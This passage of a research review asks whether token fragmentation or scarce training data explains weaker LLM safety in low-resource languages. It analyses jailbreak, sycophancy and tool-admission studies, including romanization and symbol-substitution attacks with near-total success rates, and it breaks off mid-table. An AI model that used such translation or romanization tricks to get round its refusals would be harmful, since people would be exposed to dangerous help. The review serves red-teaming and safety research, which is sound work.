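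Lundin and colleagues measured accuracy, not safety, but both they and Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o. For that model, the correlation between fertility and accuracy averaged −0.37 over the five subjects in the first study, and the correlation between accuracy and unsafe answers was −0.83 in the second. If fertility affected refusals only through accuracy, its correlation with unsafe answers would be the product of these two, about 0.31. This estimate is rough because the studies' languages differ. A study would need about 80 languages to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and more after controlling for data volume.

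### Sycophancy in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* tested more languages than that comparison and makes the strongest claim for fertility. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. The study covered six open models, 38 languages and 33 topics, with 150 prompts per topic in each language. For each prompt, it supplied two fixed replies, one that agrees with the user and one that refuses or disagrees, and measured which reply the model gave a higher probability. It classed 19 languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource and 5 (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) as "zero-shot", meaning they are almost absent from instruction training.

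| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | Gap, high to zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 points |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 points |

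The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages appears in every model. But a model that can't read the language would choose between the two replies at random and score about 50%. Four of the six zero-shot rates lie between 45% and 57%, so these models may be guessing instead of agreeing. The gaps by topic fit this reading. Qwen's was 18.2 points on neutral topics such as technology and 19.8 on safety-critical ones such as illegal activities, and a general loss of understanding would produce similar gaps on both. However, the paper also reports rates above 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which guessing alone does not explain.

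#### What the regression contains

The paper's regression predicts each language's sycophancy rate from its tier, language family and script. Adding family and script to tier raised R², the share of variance explained, by 0.175 to 0.312. The paper takes this as evidence that structural features of languages matter beyond resources, and links the effect of script to fragmentation. However, the regression does not include fertility, and extra categories raise R² even if they have no real effect.

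The number of extra categories is large. The 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, and 13 of those scripts belong to one language each. A coefficient for the Khmer script can only describe Khmer, so it absorbs anything unusual about that language, including its data volume and the quality of its translations. If the regression gives every tier, family and script its own coefficient, it fits 22 of the 38 languages exactly and leaves 12 degrees of freedom. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

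$$\bar{R}^2 = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of languages, 38, and $p$ the number of independent predictors. That is 2 for the tiers alone and 25 for the full regression.

| Model | R², tiers alone | R², with family and script | Adjusted R², tiers alone | Adjusted R², with family and script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.324 | 0.610 | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.610 | 0.785 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
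| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.333 | 0.646 | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.672 | 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.479 | 0.745 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.716 | 0.905 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

After the correction, adding family and script makes the regression worse for five models and leaves it almost unchanged for Sarvam-M. The penalty would be smaller if the study merged some categories before fitting, but as its equation is written, the regression gives no good evidence that script matters once the tier is known.

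#### How the study tests fertility

The study tests fertility separately by computing the Spearman correlation between tokens per word and the sycophancy rate in each model. It describes the correlation as strong in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, but Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M do not follow this pattern. These correlations do not hold the tier fixed, so scarce data could explain them entirely. Adding fertility to the regression with the three tiers would have used only one degree of freedom. The control would still have been weak, because three tiers can't capture differences in available text between languages in the same tier, such as Hindi and Nepali.

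The way the paper counts words also ties its results to tokenization for reasons unrelated to safety. It splits text at spaces, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese put no spaces between words, so a whole phrase counts as one word and fertility appears much higher than it is. These are three of the five zero-shot languages, the group with the highest sycophancy, so the error strengthens the correlation. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have the same problem, but they are high-resource languages with lower sycophancy, so they weaken it. The net effect is unclear. Using tokens per character or a parity ratio would have avoided the problem.

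The second is the score used to compare the two replies, which is the average log-probability per token:

$$S = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{N}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $N$ the number of tokens in the reply. $N$ depends on the tokenizer, so the tokenizer can change which reply wins. Suppose that a model gives the agreeing reply a total log-probability of −60 and the disagreeing reply −50, which makes the disagreeing reply far more likely. If the tokenizer splits each reply into 25 tokens, the scores are −2.4 and −2.0, and the disagreeing reply wins. If a different tokenizer splits the agreeing reply into 60 tokens and the disagreeing one into 40, the scores are −1.0 and −1.25, and the study would record sycophancy. Uneven splitting could also favour the disagreeing reply, so this example doesn't prove a bias towards sycophancy in fragmented languages. But fertility can change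 the outcome even when the total probability of each reply stays the same.

The paper nevertheless describes its evidence on fertility as causal. It relies on Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which show little or no penalty in the Indian languages they were built for, but the paper attributes this to both their tokenizers and their training data. Sycophancy also differs from jailbreaking. Only 4 of the 33 topics are safety-critical, and a model that prefers a sentence agreeing that tax is theft may still refuse to explain how to evade tax.

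### The one regression with both variables

Yoo and colleagues included both fertility and data volume in the regression described above. Fertility still predicted how similar a language's assistant axis is to the English one (a coefficient of −0.43), but not the axis's length. Common Crawl share predicted both, with a larger coefficient for length (0.758) than for similarity (0.485).

The result for length is not significant, but the size of fertility's effect remains uncertain. In a regression with two standardized predictors, both coefficients have the same standard error, which the published p-values imply is about 0.14. This gives a fertility coefficient for length of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.21. The interval for similarity is −0.72 to −0.14. These intervals overlap, so the data don't clearly show that fertility matters for one property of the axis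 and not the other.

The published coefficients also imply a correlation of about −0.65 between fertility and Common Crawl share. This is weaker than the −0.8 in the invented example above, so 30 languages are enough for at least a rough estimate of each effect. Researchers could run the same regression with attack success as the outcome.

One reason for caution about the −0.43 is that the outcome partly depends on token counts. Yoo and colleagues find the axis by averaging the model's activations over all the tokens of a reply, and they point out that averaging over many fragments with little meaning could by itself make the axis shorter and less like the English one. Fertility could then predict the measurement without predicting how the model behaves.

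Chinese may also inflate the fertility coefficient. Among high-resource languages, its axis is the least similar to the English one, at 0.62 against a group average of 0.85. Yoo and colleagues suspect this reflects what Qwen3's developer taught the model in Chinese. Their fertility measure, tokens per character, also makes Chinese look more fragmented than it is, so the regression can attribute some of its unusual axis to fertility. When they switched to tokens per word and dropped Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, the coefficient of Common Crawl share for similarity rose from 0.49 to 0.65. Fertility probably explained less in the remaining 26 languages.

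Swahili had the least English-like axis, at 0.38. It uses Latin letters and has one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl in the sample, so this case fits data scarcity better than fragmentation.

In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, the axis influenced jailbreak success, but the differences between languages' axes mattered much less. They added a role-play jailbreak to the MultiJail prompts in nine languages, and Qwen3 gave clear harmful help in 51.1% of cases. Pushing the model's activations towards the assistant end of the axis cut this to 22.9%, and pushing them towards the other end raised it to 57.7%. Pushing them away from the assistant end along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 points more harmful help than pushing them along the English axis. The fertility regression covers only Qwen3, although Yoo and colleagues repeated some of the other analyses on two more models.

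### What a direct test would look like

None of these five studies regresses attack success on both fertility and data volume. Zhang and colleagues and Atil and colleagues measured harmful answers but not fertility. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* and Lundin and colleagues measured fertility but had no continuous measure of data volume, and their outcomes were agreement and exam accuracy.

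A regression across languages does not have to rely on Common Crawl, because the same language has a different fertility in each model. Researchers who test several models could fit

$$S_{m,l} = a_m + b_l + \beta F_{m,l} + \varepsilon_{m,l}$$

where $S_{m,l}$ is the attack success rate of model $m$ in language $l$, $F_{m,l}$ is the fertility of that language under the model's tokenizer, and $\varepsilon_{m,l}$ is the error. The term $a_m$ absorbs how safe each model is in general. The term $b_l$ absorbs everything about a language that is the same for all models, such as the amount of its text on the web, its grammar and the quality of the translated prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ then depends only on differences in how the models' tokenizers split the same languages. Six models and 38 languages, as in the sycophancy study, would give 228 data points.

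The weakness of this design is that $b_l$ can't absorb differences between developers. A company that builds a better tokenizer for Hindi usually also trains its model on more Hindi text and refusals. Hindi fertility would then be lowest in the models with the most Hindi data, and $\beta$ would include the effect of the data as well as that of the tokenizer.

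## Languages with similar resources but different scripts

Comparing two languages inside the same model removes the differences between developers. The ideal pair has about the same amount of training text, but the tokenizer splits one language much more than the other. If fragmentation matters, the model should give harmful answers more often in the more fragmented language. Amharic (Ge'ez script) and Hausa (Latin script) come close to this design, as do Lao (Lao script) and Haitian Creole (Latin script).

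### How well the languages match

The comparison depends on how similar the two languages' resources are. Two languages in the low-resource tier can easily differ tenfold in training text. Suppose attack success falls by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training text, and fertility has no effect. A language with three times as much text as its partner would still have a success rate about 5 points lower, and a researcher could mistake that difference for an effect of script.

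Researchers also disagree about which resource tier individual languages belong in. Swahili and Hausa are both low-resource by Common Crawl share, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) puts Swahili in a middle tier because it has many speakers and appears in more curated datasets.

Two languages with the same amount of training text can still differ in things like the quality of the translated prompts and the number of refusal examples. Testing more models does little to fix this, because the two languages stay the same.

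### Amharic and Hausa in TukaBench

Akinode and colleagues place Amharic and Hausa in comparable resource tiers. Amharic is the only one of their seven African languages that doesn't use Latin letters. They used three sets of harmful prompts:

- 100 prompts translated from JailbreakBench, an English benchmark
- the same 100 prompts adapted to African settings
- 343 new prompts about local harms, such as forging the results of West African school exams

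People in Nigeria wrote the third set in English, and the researchers removed prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Native speakers then corrected machine translations of all three sets. The table gives the results for the 343 local prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers, Hausa | Harmful answers, Amharic | Deflections, Hausa | Deflections, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 17.8% | 14.9% | 43.7% |
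| GPT-5.2 | 9.6% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 31.2% |
| Grok-3 | 36.7% | 13.1% | 19.2% | 50.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | 16.3% | 18.4% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.9% | 14.9% | 30.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7% | 11.9% | 18.1% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 16.3% | 11.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.1% | 19.8% | 18.9% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 14.9% | 18.4% | 23.3% | 40.2% |

All nine models deflected more often in Amharic than in Hausa, but only four gave harmful answers more often. GPT-5.2's jailbreak success rates in the two languages, 11.9% and 9.6%, have overlapping confidence intervals. Counting deflections as successes would raise these rates to 43.1% in Amharic and 17.8% in Hausa.

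Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the translated prompts clearly contradict the fragmentation account. The model gave harmful answers to 8% of the prompts in Amharic and 34% in Hausa. Poor understanding of Amharic probably doesn't explain the difference, because the model refused 87% of the Amharic prompts and deflected only 5%. It refused 45% of the Hausa prompts.

A stronger attack gave equally mixed results. It replaces letters in the prompt with symbols such as # and *, which probably breaks words into even more tokens, and then uses fewer symbols until the model complies. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 69% of the translated prompts in Amharic and 22% in Hausa, while GPT-5.2 gave them to 19% and 31%.

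#### Is the script responsible for the deflections?

Akinode and colleagues suggest that script is the main reason for the extra deflections in Amharic. They cite Lundin and colleagues' finding that tokenizers split Ge'ez text much more than Latin text, and propose that this makes the prompts harder to understand. They did not count tokens or test the idea, and their results fit it only partly. The averages below, calculated from their published rates for the nine models, differ widely between the three sets of prompts.

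| Prompts | Harmful answers, Hausa | Harmful answers, Amharic | Deflections, Hausa | Deflections, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated (100) | 13.9% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Adapted (100) | 18.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 22.1% |
| Local (343) | 20.4% | 15.8% | 17.0% | 37.5% |

Amharic uses the same script in all three sets, but its extra deflections range from none on the translated prompts to 20 points on the local ones. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers made the prompts. Hausa is spoken in Nigeria, where the local prompts originated, so the Hausa versions probably needed less adaptation than the Amharic ones. One Amharic translator also handled the translated and adapted sets, and another handled the local set. Fragmentation could still contribute, since local names are likely to be rare and to split into more tokens than ordinary words.

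Models also deflected harmless prompts, at rates across eight models of 31% in Amharic, 24% in Hausa and 13% in English. Much of the problem therefore appears to be ordinary misunderstanding. Deflection rates on harmful prompts may understate this misunderstanding, because a model that recognizes one alarming word can refuse without understanding the rest of the sentence.

#### Newer models and mixed-language prompts

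Newer models deflected less often, but some of Grok's deflections turned into harmful answers. Between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, deflections of the local Amharic prompts fell from 50.1% to 27.4%. Refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%, and harmful answers from 13.1% to 18.4%. In Hausa, which Grok-3 already understood better, harmful answers fell from 36.7% to 16.3%. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Amharic deflections fell from 43.7% to 31.2% and harmful answers from 17.8% to 11.9%.

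Mixing English words into the prompts, as many bilingual speakers do, also reduced deflections, more in Amharic than in Hausa. GPT-4o's deflection rate fell by 16.9 points in Amharic and 4.7 in Hausa, and GPT-5.2's fell by 16.0 and 1.5. The rate of harmful answers in Amharic changed little, rising by 2 points for GPT-4o and falling by 3.5 for GPT-5.2. English words take fewer tokens, and models have also seen far more English, so either could explain the drop in deflections.

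### What native speakers found

Three native speakers of each language labelled 250 replies in that language, five models' responses to the same 50 prompts. The GPT-4.1 judge agreed with the speakers' majority label on 69.5% of the Hausa replies and 57.0% of the Amharic ones. Two other judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, also agreed with the speakers about 13 percentage points less often in Amharic than in Hausa.

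The speakers found a larger difference between the two languages than the automated judge did on the full prompt sets.

| Language | Script | Refused | Jailbroken | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | Latin | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Igbo | Latin | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

The Amharic figures are uncertain because the three speakers each chose a different label for 36 of the 250 replies, compared with 8 in Hausa. The published percentages cover all 250 replies, so each tie must be counted in some category. If all 36 were counted as deflection, the deflection rate without them would be 57%, still about six times the Hausa rate.

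Swahili and Hausa both use Latin letters and fall into the same Common Crawl tier, yet the speakers judged 18 points more of the Hausa replies to be jailbroken. The 26-point difference between Hausa and Amharic, where the more fragmented Amharic did better, is therefore not much larger than a loosely matched pair can show without a change of script. Deflection rates differ by less than a point between Swahili and Hausa, but by 54 points between Hausa and Amharic.

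A language can produce many deflections without an unusual script. Igbo uses Latin letters, and the speakers counted 51% of the Igbo replies as deflections. Akinode and colleagues place Igbo in their lowest resource tier, so scarce data is the likelier cause. Ifebi and colleagues also found high failure rates in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, which all use Latin letters.

### Amharic and Hausa in smaller models

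Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English refusal direction in either Amharic or Hausa. This is weaker evidence against an effect of script than it seems, because they translated the harmful prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety benchmark, but took the harmless ones from unrelated collections in each language. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore reflects topic and style as well as harmfulness.

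They also measured how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the local language. On literal translations, the total probability averaged 3.57% for Hausa and 0.18% for Amharic. This fits the fragmentation account, but the averages for Swahili (0.22%) and Twi (0.23%), which also use Latin letters, were almost as low as Amharic's.

Oppong and colleagues prefer a measure that averages the log-probability over the tokens of the refusal, and it reverses the ranking. Amharic scored −1.28 and Hausa −1.56, so Amharic appeared more likely to trigger a refusal. They chose the average to correct for differences in tokenization, but it has the same flaw as the per-token score in the sycophancy study. Once a model has produced the first byte of an Amharic letter, the remaining bytes are often easy to predict, which raises the average.

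For example, if a refusal takes 12 tokens in Amharic and 3 in Hausa, the averages above give total log-probabilities of −15.4 for Amharic and −4.7 for Hausa. The Hausa refusal is then more than 40,000 times as likely, but it scores worse because its average log-probability per token is lower.

Native speakers who read the models' replies also reported severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen2.5 and high instability in Mistral, which answered a request for antidepressants by repeating strings that are not Amharic words. Qwen2.5 answered one Amharic prompt in Chinese. The models also failed in Latin-script languages. Qwen2.5 replied in French to prompts in Twi, a language of Ghana, and guessed that they were in Wolof.

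Oppong and colleagues name fragmentation as a possible confounder in their measurements, particularly for Amharic. They also note that no open model of this size has had explicit safety training in African languages, so they had no example of successful transfer for comparison.

It is hard to judge whether a model understood a request, even from a single reply. The main text of their paper says that Mistral clearly understood a Swahili request to find a buyer for stolen goods and complied, but the note beside the example says that the model failed to understand the literal version and only partly understood the localized one.

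### Lao and Haitian Creole

The second pair comes from an experiment on models that can open web pages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, took 296 harmful requests from HarmBench and added to each the address of a page that helps with it. Their tool admission rate is the share of requests for which a model opens the page. When a model opened the page, GPT-4o judged whether the model's final answer was harmful.

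The study tested ten models and translated only the request, keeping the page and the model's instructions in English. The models opened more pages in every other language than they did in English, and the increase was much larger for the four languages with little text. To check that the models weren't just opening everything, the study also included requests for harmless summaries of the same pages in five of the seven languages. Between English and Igbo, the four commercial models' rate for harmful requests rose from 39% to 73%, while their rate for harmless requests stayed near 95%.

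Lao has about 0.1 billion tokens in mC4, and Haitian Creole has about 0.2 billion. Igbo, with 0.09 billion, is an even closer match for Lao. The first two rows below are averages of the published rates for all ten models.

| | English | Lao | Haitian Creole | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for which the model opened the page | 46.9% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| Harmful answers after opening the page | 55.5% | 55.7% | 51.7% | 62.6% |
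| Page opened and answer harmful, four commercial models | 17.7% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 55.3% |
| Page opened and answer harmful, four small open models | 32.3% | 45.4% | 50.5% | 46.7% |

The models opened pages almost equally often in Lao and in the two Latin-script languages. Four of the ten models opened pages for more than 93% of requests in both Lao and Haitian Creole, so their rates for the two languages could differ only slightly. The other six averaged 59.7% for Lao and 63.2% for Haitian Creole, so the rate still does not appear higher in Lao, the more fragmented language.

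Opening a page is a limited test of understanding, because a model may recognize the web address without being able to read the Lao around it. Nawal and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the four commercial models with requests that asked them to consult the web but gave no address. The models opened pages for 37.2% of the Lao requests and 39.5% of the Haitian Creole ones, compared with 14.9% of the English ones.

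Nawal and colleagues also tested Amharic separately on the same ten models. The average admission rate was 70.2%, between the rates for Swahili (65.8%) and Igbo. They did not test Hausa.

#### How closely Lao and Haitian Creole match

Haitian Creole probably has a larger advantage over Lao than the mC4 figures suggest. Those figures count tokens, which inflates the size of the Lao corpus if Lao text is split into more tokens. Haitian Creole also takes most of its vocabulary from French, so a model trained on plenty of French can understand it better than its own corpus size implies. Lao is close to Thai, but the two have different scripts, which probably limits how much a model can apply from Thai to Lao. If scarcity raised admission, Lao should have had higher admission than Haitian Creole, but it did not.

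The translations differ in quality too. A strict automated check accepted 96.6% of the Haitian Creole requests, 88.5% of the Lao ones and 74.0% of the Igbo ones. No native speaker checked the translations or the harmfulness labels in these three languages. When Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled some of the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 84.9% of those in Haitian Creole and 72.7% of those in Lao. GPT-4o may therefore be a less reliable judge in Lao, as it was in Amharic.

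### Why bytes per character is not fertility

Nawal and colleagues used the average number of bytes per character in each language to test whether tokenization could explain the admission rates. Across the seven languages, this average had a correlation of −0.16 with admission (p = 0.74). They treat bytes per character as a measure of fertility and note that Igbo, at 1.14, has fertility similar to English but one of the largest increases in admission.

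However, bytes per character depends only on how UTF-8 stores a script, while fertility also depends on the merges the tokenizer has learned. OpenAI's newer tokenizer cut the fertility of the Gujarati greeting by more than three quarters, although its letters still take three bytes each. The ten models use several tokenizers, so the fertility of Hindi or Lao varies between tokenizers, while its bytes per character stay the same.

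The sample also includes only seven languages. The 95% confidence interval around −0.16 runs from about −0.82 to 0.67, so the test can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

The number of bytes per character limits how many tokens a text can produce. The Lao greeting *sabaidee* has seven characters in Lao script and takes 21 bytes, while Haitian Creole's *bonjou* has six characters and takes six bytes. A tokenizer with no useful merges for either language would produce 21 tokens for the Lao word and six for the Haitian Creole one. Lao therefore very likely has higher fertility than Haitian Creole in most of these models, but the paper doesn't report the token counts needed to tell how much higher. Since Lao has no spaces between words, the parity ratio would be the fairest measure. The paper also romanizes Hindi and Chinese requests, which compares scripts within the same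 language.

The amount of text predicts admission rates far better than bytes per character does. Across the seven languages, the correlation between the logarithm of mC4 size and the average admission rate is −0.98, and each tenfold decrease in text is associated with an admission rate about 7 points higher. Leaving out English does not change the correlation. Seven languages is a small sample, however. The amount of safety training also probably follows the amount of text, so the correlation can't separate their effects.

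### Separating understanding from compliance

Weaker understanding of Amharic could hide higher compliance in the rates of harmful answers. Dividing harmful answers by the sum of harmful answers and refusals excludes deflections and gives a rough estimate of compliance among the requests a model understood. The table uses the average rates of the nine models in TukaBench.

| Prompts | English | Hausa | Amharic |
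|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 5.9% | 15.2% | 11.9% |
| Adapted | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| Local | 24.3% | 24.6% | 25.3% |

Compliance in Amharic is almost the same as in Hausa on two sets of prompts and lower on the third. I see no sign that fragmentation made the models more willing to help once they had understood the request. On the local prompts, compliance in the three languages is within about a percentage point, even though models deflected 38% of the Amharic prompts and 8% of the English ones. Based on the native speakers' labels, which cover fewer replies, compliance is 53% in Hausa and 59% in Amharic. This difference is within sampling error because only 92 Amharic replies were not deflections.

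The estimate assumes that models understood every prompt they refused. It would also be biased if the prompts they understood in Amharic were simpler, or easier to recognize as harmful, than the ones they deflected.

The models understood Lao less well than Haitian Creole, but mainly in the case of the open models. Nawal and colleagues had another model sort the non-harmful answers into refusals and failures, which were misunderstood, garbled or otherwise unusable answers. In the four smallest models, failures made up 71% of the non-harmful answers in Lao and 54% in Haitian Creole. In the two mid-sized models, they made up 22% in Lao and 8% in Haitian Creole. In the four commercial models, they made up 8% in Lao and 10% in Haitian Creole.

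The small models often failed to understand the requests. When asked to summarize the goal of each request in English, they correctly identified 99% of the goals from English requests but between 10% and 48% from requests in the four languages with little text.

The six stronger models give the best evidence in these pairs that fragmentation affects compliance. After opening a page, the commercial models gave harmful answers 55% of the time in Lao and 45% in Haitian Creole, and the mid-sized models did so 69% and 59% of the time. If the models understood both languages, the 10-point gap could mean that the harm signal was weaker in Lao. But the commercial models gave harmful answers even more often in Igbo (76%), although Igbo uses Latin letters and has about as much text as Lao.

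## One language written in two scripts

Comparing two written forms of one language comes closer to isolating the effect of fragmentation than comparing Lao with Igbo, which differ in grammar and in the quality of the translated prompts as well as in script. Many Hindi and Bengali speakers type their language in Latin letters (romanization), and a researcher can send a model the same request in both forms, which changes the tokens but not the language.

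The amount of training text differs between the two scripts. Publishers print Hindi in Devanagari, while romanized Hindi appears mostly in social media posts and messages, so a model has usually seen less of it. Refusal examples in romanized Hindi are probably rarer still. The comparison is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of fertility alone, but it can help distinguish the explanations. If romanization reduces both the token count and the amount of training text, fragmentation predicts fewer harmful answers, while data scarcity and safety coverage predict more.

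Romanization can also blur meaning. Romanized Bengali has no standard spelling and drops the distinctions between long and short vowels and between several consonants (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026, *BanglaShield*). *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bengali dialects, used fixed rules to convert romanized text back into Bengali script. Only 2% to 14% of the texts matched the original exactly, and models did no better on the restored text than on the romanized text. The paper takes this as proof that romanizing destroys information. A human reader could probably recover much of that information from context, so the loss may be smaller than the conversion suggests.

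### Which script takes more tokens

Arimbur and colleagues measured how romanization changes the token count for 12 South Asian languages. They used Dakshina, a collection of Wikipedia text that native speakers romanized, with about 10,000 strings per language. The table gives the token count of the romanized text divided by that of the same text in its native script. Romanization does not change the number of words, so this is also the ratio of the two fertilities.

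| Tokenizer | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Urdu | Range, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25–0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28–0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.45–0.88 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.17–1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 0.15–1.37 |
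| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 0.30 | 0.20–1.86 |

On GPT-4's tokenizer, romanized Hindi needs 40% of the tokens that Devanagari needs, because the tokenizer can reuse merges learned from English. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary handles Indian scripts much better, so the two forms need about the same number of tokens. On Sarvam-1, an Indian tokenizer, romanized text takes 55% to 86% more tokens than native script in nine of the languages. Urdu, Sindhi and Sinhala are the exceptions, and Sarvam-1 splits at least Urdu and Sindhi very heavily in their native scripts.

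The fragmentation account therefore predicts that the effect of romanization depends on the tokenizer. Romanizing a harmful Hindi request should make a model with GPT-4's tokenizer refuse more often and a model with Sarvam-1's tokenizer refuse less often. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it should make little difference.

Dakshina contains carefully romanized encyclopedia text, so the ratios may differ for the casual spelling people use in chats. *5-Dialects-BN* found a ratio of 0.34 for Bengali on Llama 3.1's tokenizer and 1.00 on Gemma 4's. Its ratio for GPT-4o mini was 0.79, lower than the table's 0.96 for the GPT-4o tokenizer, possibly because dialect words in Bengali script split into more tokens than standard ones.

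### Romanized requests in Minionese

Ifebi and colleagues ran the widest test of romanized harmful requests. They took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and put all of them into 18 languages in four ways:

- plain translation
- romanized translation
- English with only the words that make the request harmful translated
- translation into the language, back into English and into the language again

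They sent the prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, and sorted the languages into four resource tiers.

With plain translations, attacks succeeded more often in languages with fewer resources. The average success rate against Llama was about 8% in the five top-tier languages, which include English and Chinese, and over 70% in the two lowest tiers. Hindi was an exception, with a rate of only 15% despite being in the third tier.

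Romanization raised that rate from 15% to 99%. Korean on Aya rose from 14% to 98%, and romanized Chinese reached 97% on Llama. The Hindi result goes against the fragmentation account, which predicts that jailbreaks succeed more often when text splits into more tokens. Neither Arimbur and colleagues nor *5-Dialects-BN* reports a Hindi ratio for Llama's tokenizer, but romanized Bengali takes about a third as many tokens as Bengali script on that tokenizer, so romanized Hindi probably also takes fewer tokens than Hindi in Devanagari.

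Wording matters as well as script. Translating the Hindi prompts back and forth raised Llama's rate from 15% to 48%, although the text stayed in Devanagari. Part of any difference in rate between two versions of a prompt may therefore come from how the researchers produced them.

#### How far to trust the rates

The study counts a reply as a success unless WildGuard, a model that labels replies, classes it as a refusal. The researchers removed replies that were very short, contained broken characters, or were in neither English nor the language of the prompt. A fluent reply based on a misreading of the request passes all these checks. The researchers also compared some of WildGuard's labels with human ones and found full agreement, but this doesn't show that the successful replies were harmful if the labels don't separate deflections from harmful answers.

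Ifebi and colleagues attribute the jump to a loss of meaning, in which romanization destroys the model's representation of harm before it can trigger a refusal. If the model fails to detect the harm, it may also misinterpret what the request asks for, so deflections are likely here. The 99% could then include many useless replies, so it is best read as a drop in refusals from 85% to 1%.

The near-zero rates for languages that already use Latin letters are harder to explain. Qwen answered 90% of the plain Scottish Gaelic prompts and 75% of the Yoruba ones, yet the paper reports 0% for both after romanization. Romanization should change little in these languages except perhaps accents, so the rates should stay about the same. Missing or empty results would be a simpler explanation than the model refusing every romanized prompt.

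Other figures in the same column are inconsistent. The paper reports that romanized Yoruba was 38 points below the English baseline on Qwen and Scottish Gaelic was 44 points below it, but these differences should be equal if both rates are 0%. Russian was 48 points below the baseline, so the English rate must have been at least 48%. Russian is normally written in Cyrillic, so its fall contradicts the paper's conclusion that romanization raises jailbreak success for languages in non-Latin scripts.

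The opposite conversion, of French from Latin letters into a mix of Latin and Cyrillic, also had a 0% success rate. A model has seen almost no French in this form, and the text probably splits into many tokens. If the 0% result is accurate, it contradicts both the data-scarcity and fragmentation explanations.

#### What the activations show

To test whether the models recognize harm in each language, Ifebi and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They scored the probes by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. AUC was 0.85 or higher from the early layers on for languages in the first three tiers, but it fell close to 0.5 in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

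They then measured the angle between the part of the activations that carries the harm signal in each language and the same part in English. An angle of 0° means the two signals line up, and 90° means they are unrelated. The angles were 40° to 65° for the top tier and 85° to 90° for the lowest. The harm signal in rarer languages may therefore exist without pushing the activations far enough along the refusal direction.

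The researchers classed most failures as mixed, meaning both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weak. They found a few upstream failures in the lowest tier and no downstream ones. This pattern fits data scarcity better than a lack of safety examples alone, though fragmentation would also weaken the harm signal.

However, the separation scores, probes and angles all come from plain translations, so the claim that romanization destroys the harm signal remains untested. Running the same probes on the romanized Hindi prompts would test it. If AUC stayed high while refusals disappeared, the harm signal would still be present, and the missing refusals would point to a gap in safety coverage.

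### BanglaShield

Kabir and colleagues separate refusals from harmful answers more carefully than Minionese does. They collected 10,245 Bengali prompts from six public datasets and sorted them into safe, offensive, harmful and severe. A translation model romanized every prompt. A third version has English, Hindi or Urdu words in place of about 40% of the original words. All three versions of a prompt share the same label, so each comparison uses the same requests.

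Six models answered the 1,351 unsafe test prompts. Offensive prompts insult someone without asking for harmful help, and an appropriate reply to them is a useful answer. An appropriate reply to a harmful or severe prompt is a refusal or a safe alternative. Two language models judged each reply, and a third settled disagreements. The table combines the 538 harmful and 499 severe prompts, and its shares of appropriate replies are calculated from the published rates for the two groups.

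| Model | Appropriate, Bengali script | Appropriate, romanized | Complied, Bengali script | Complied, romanized |
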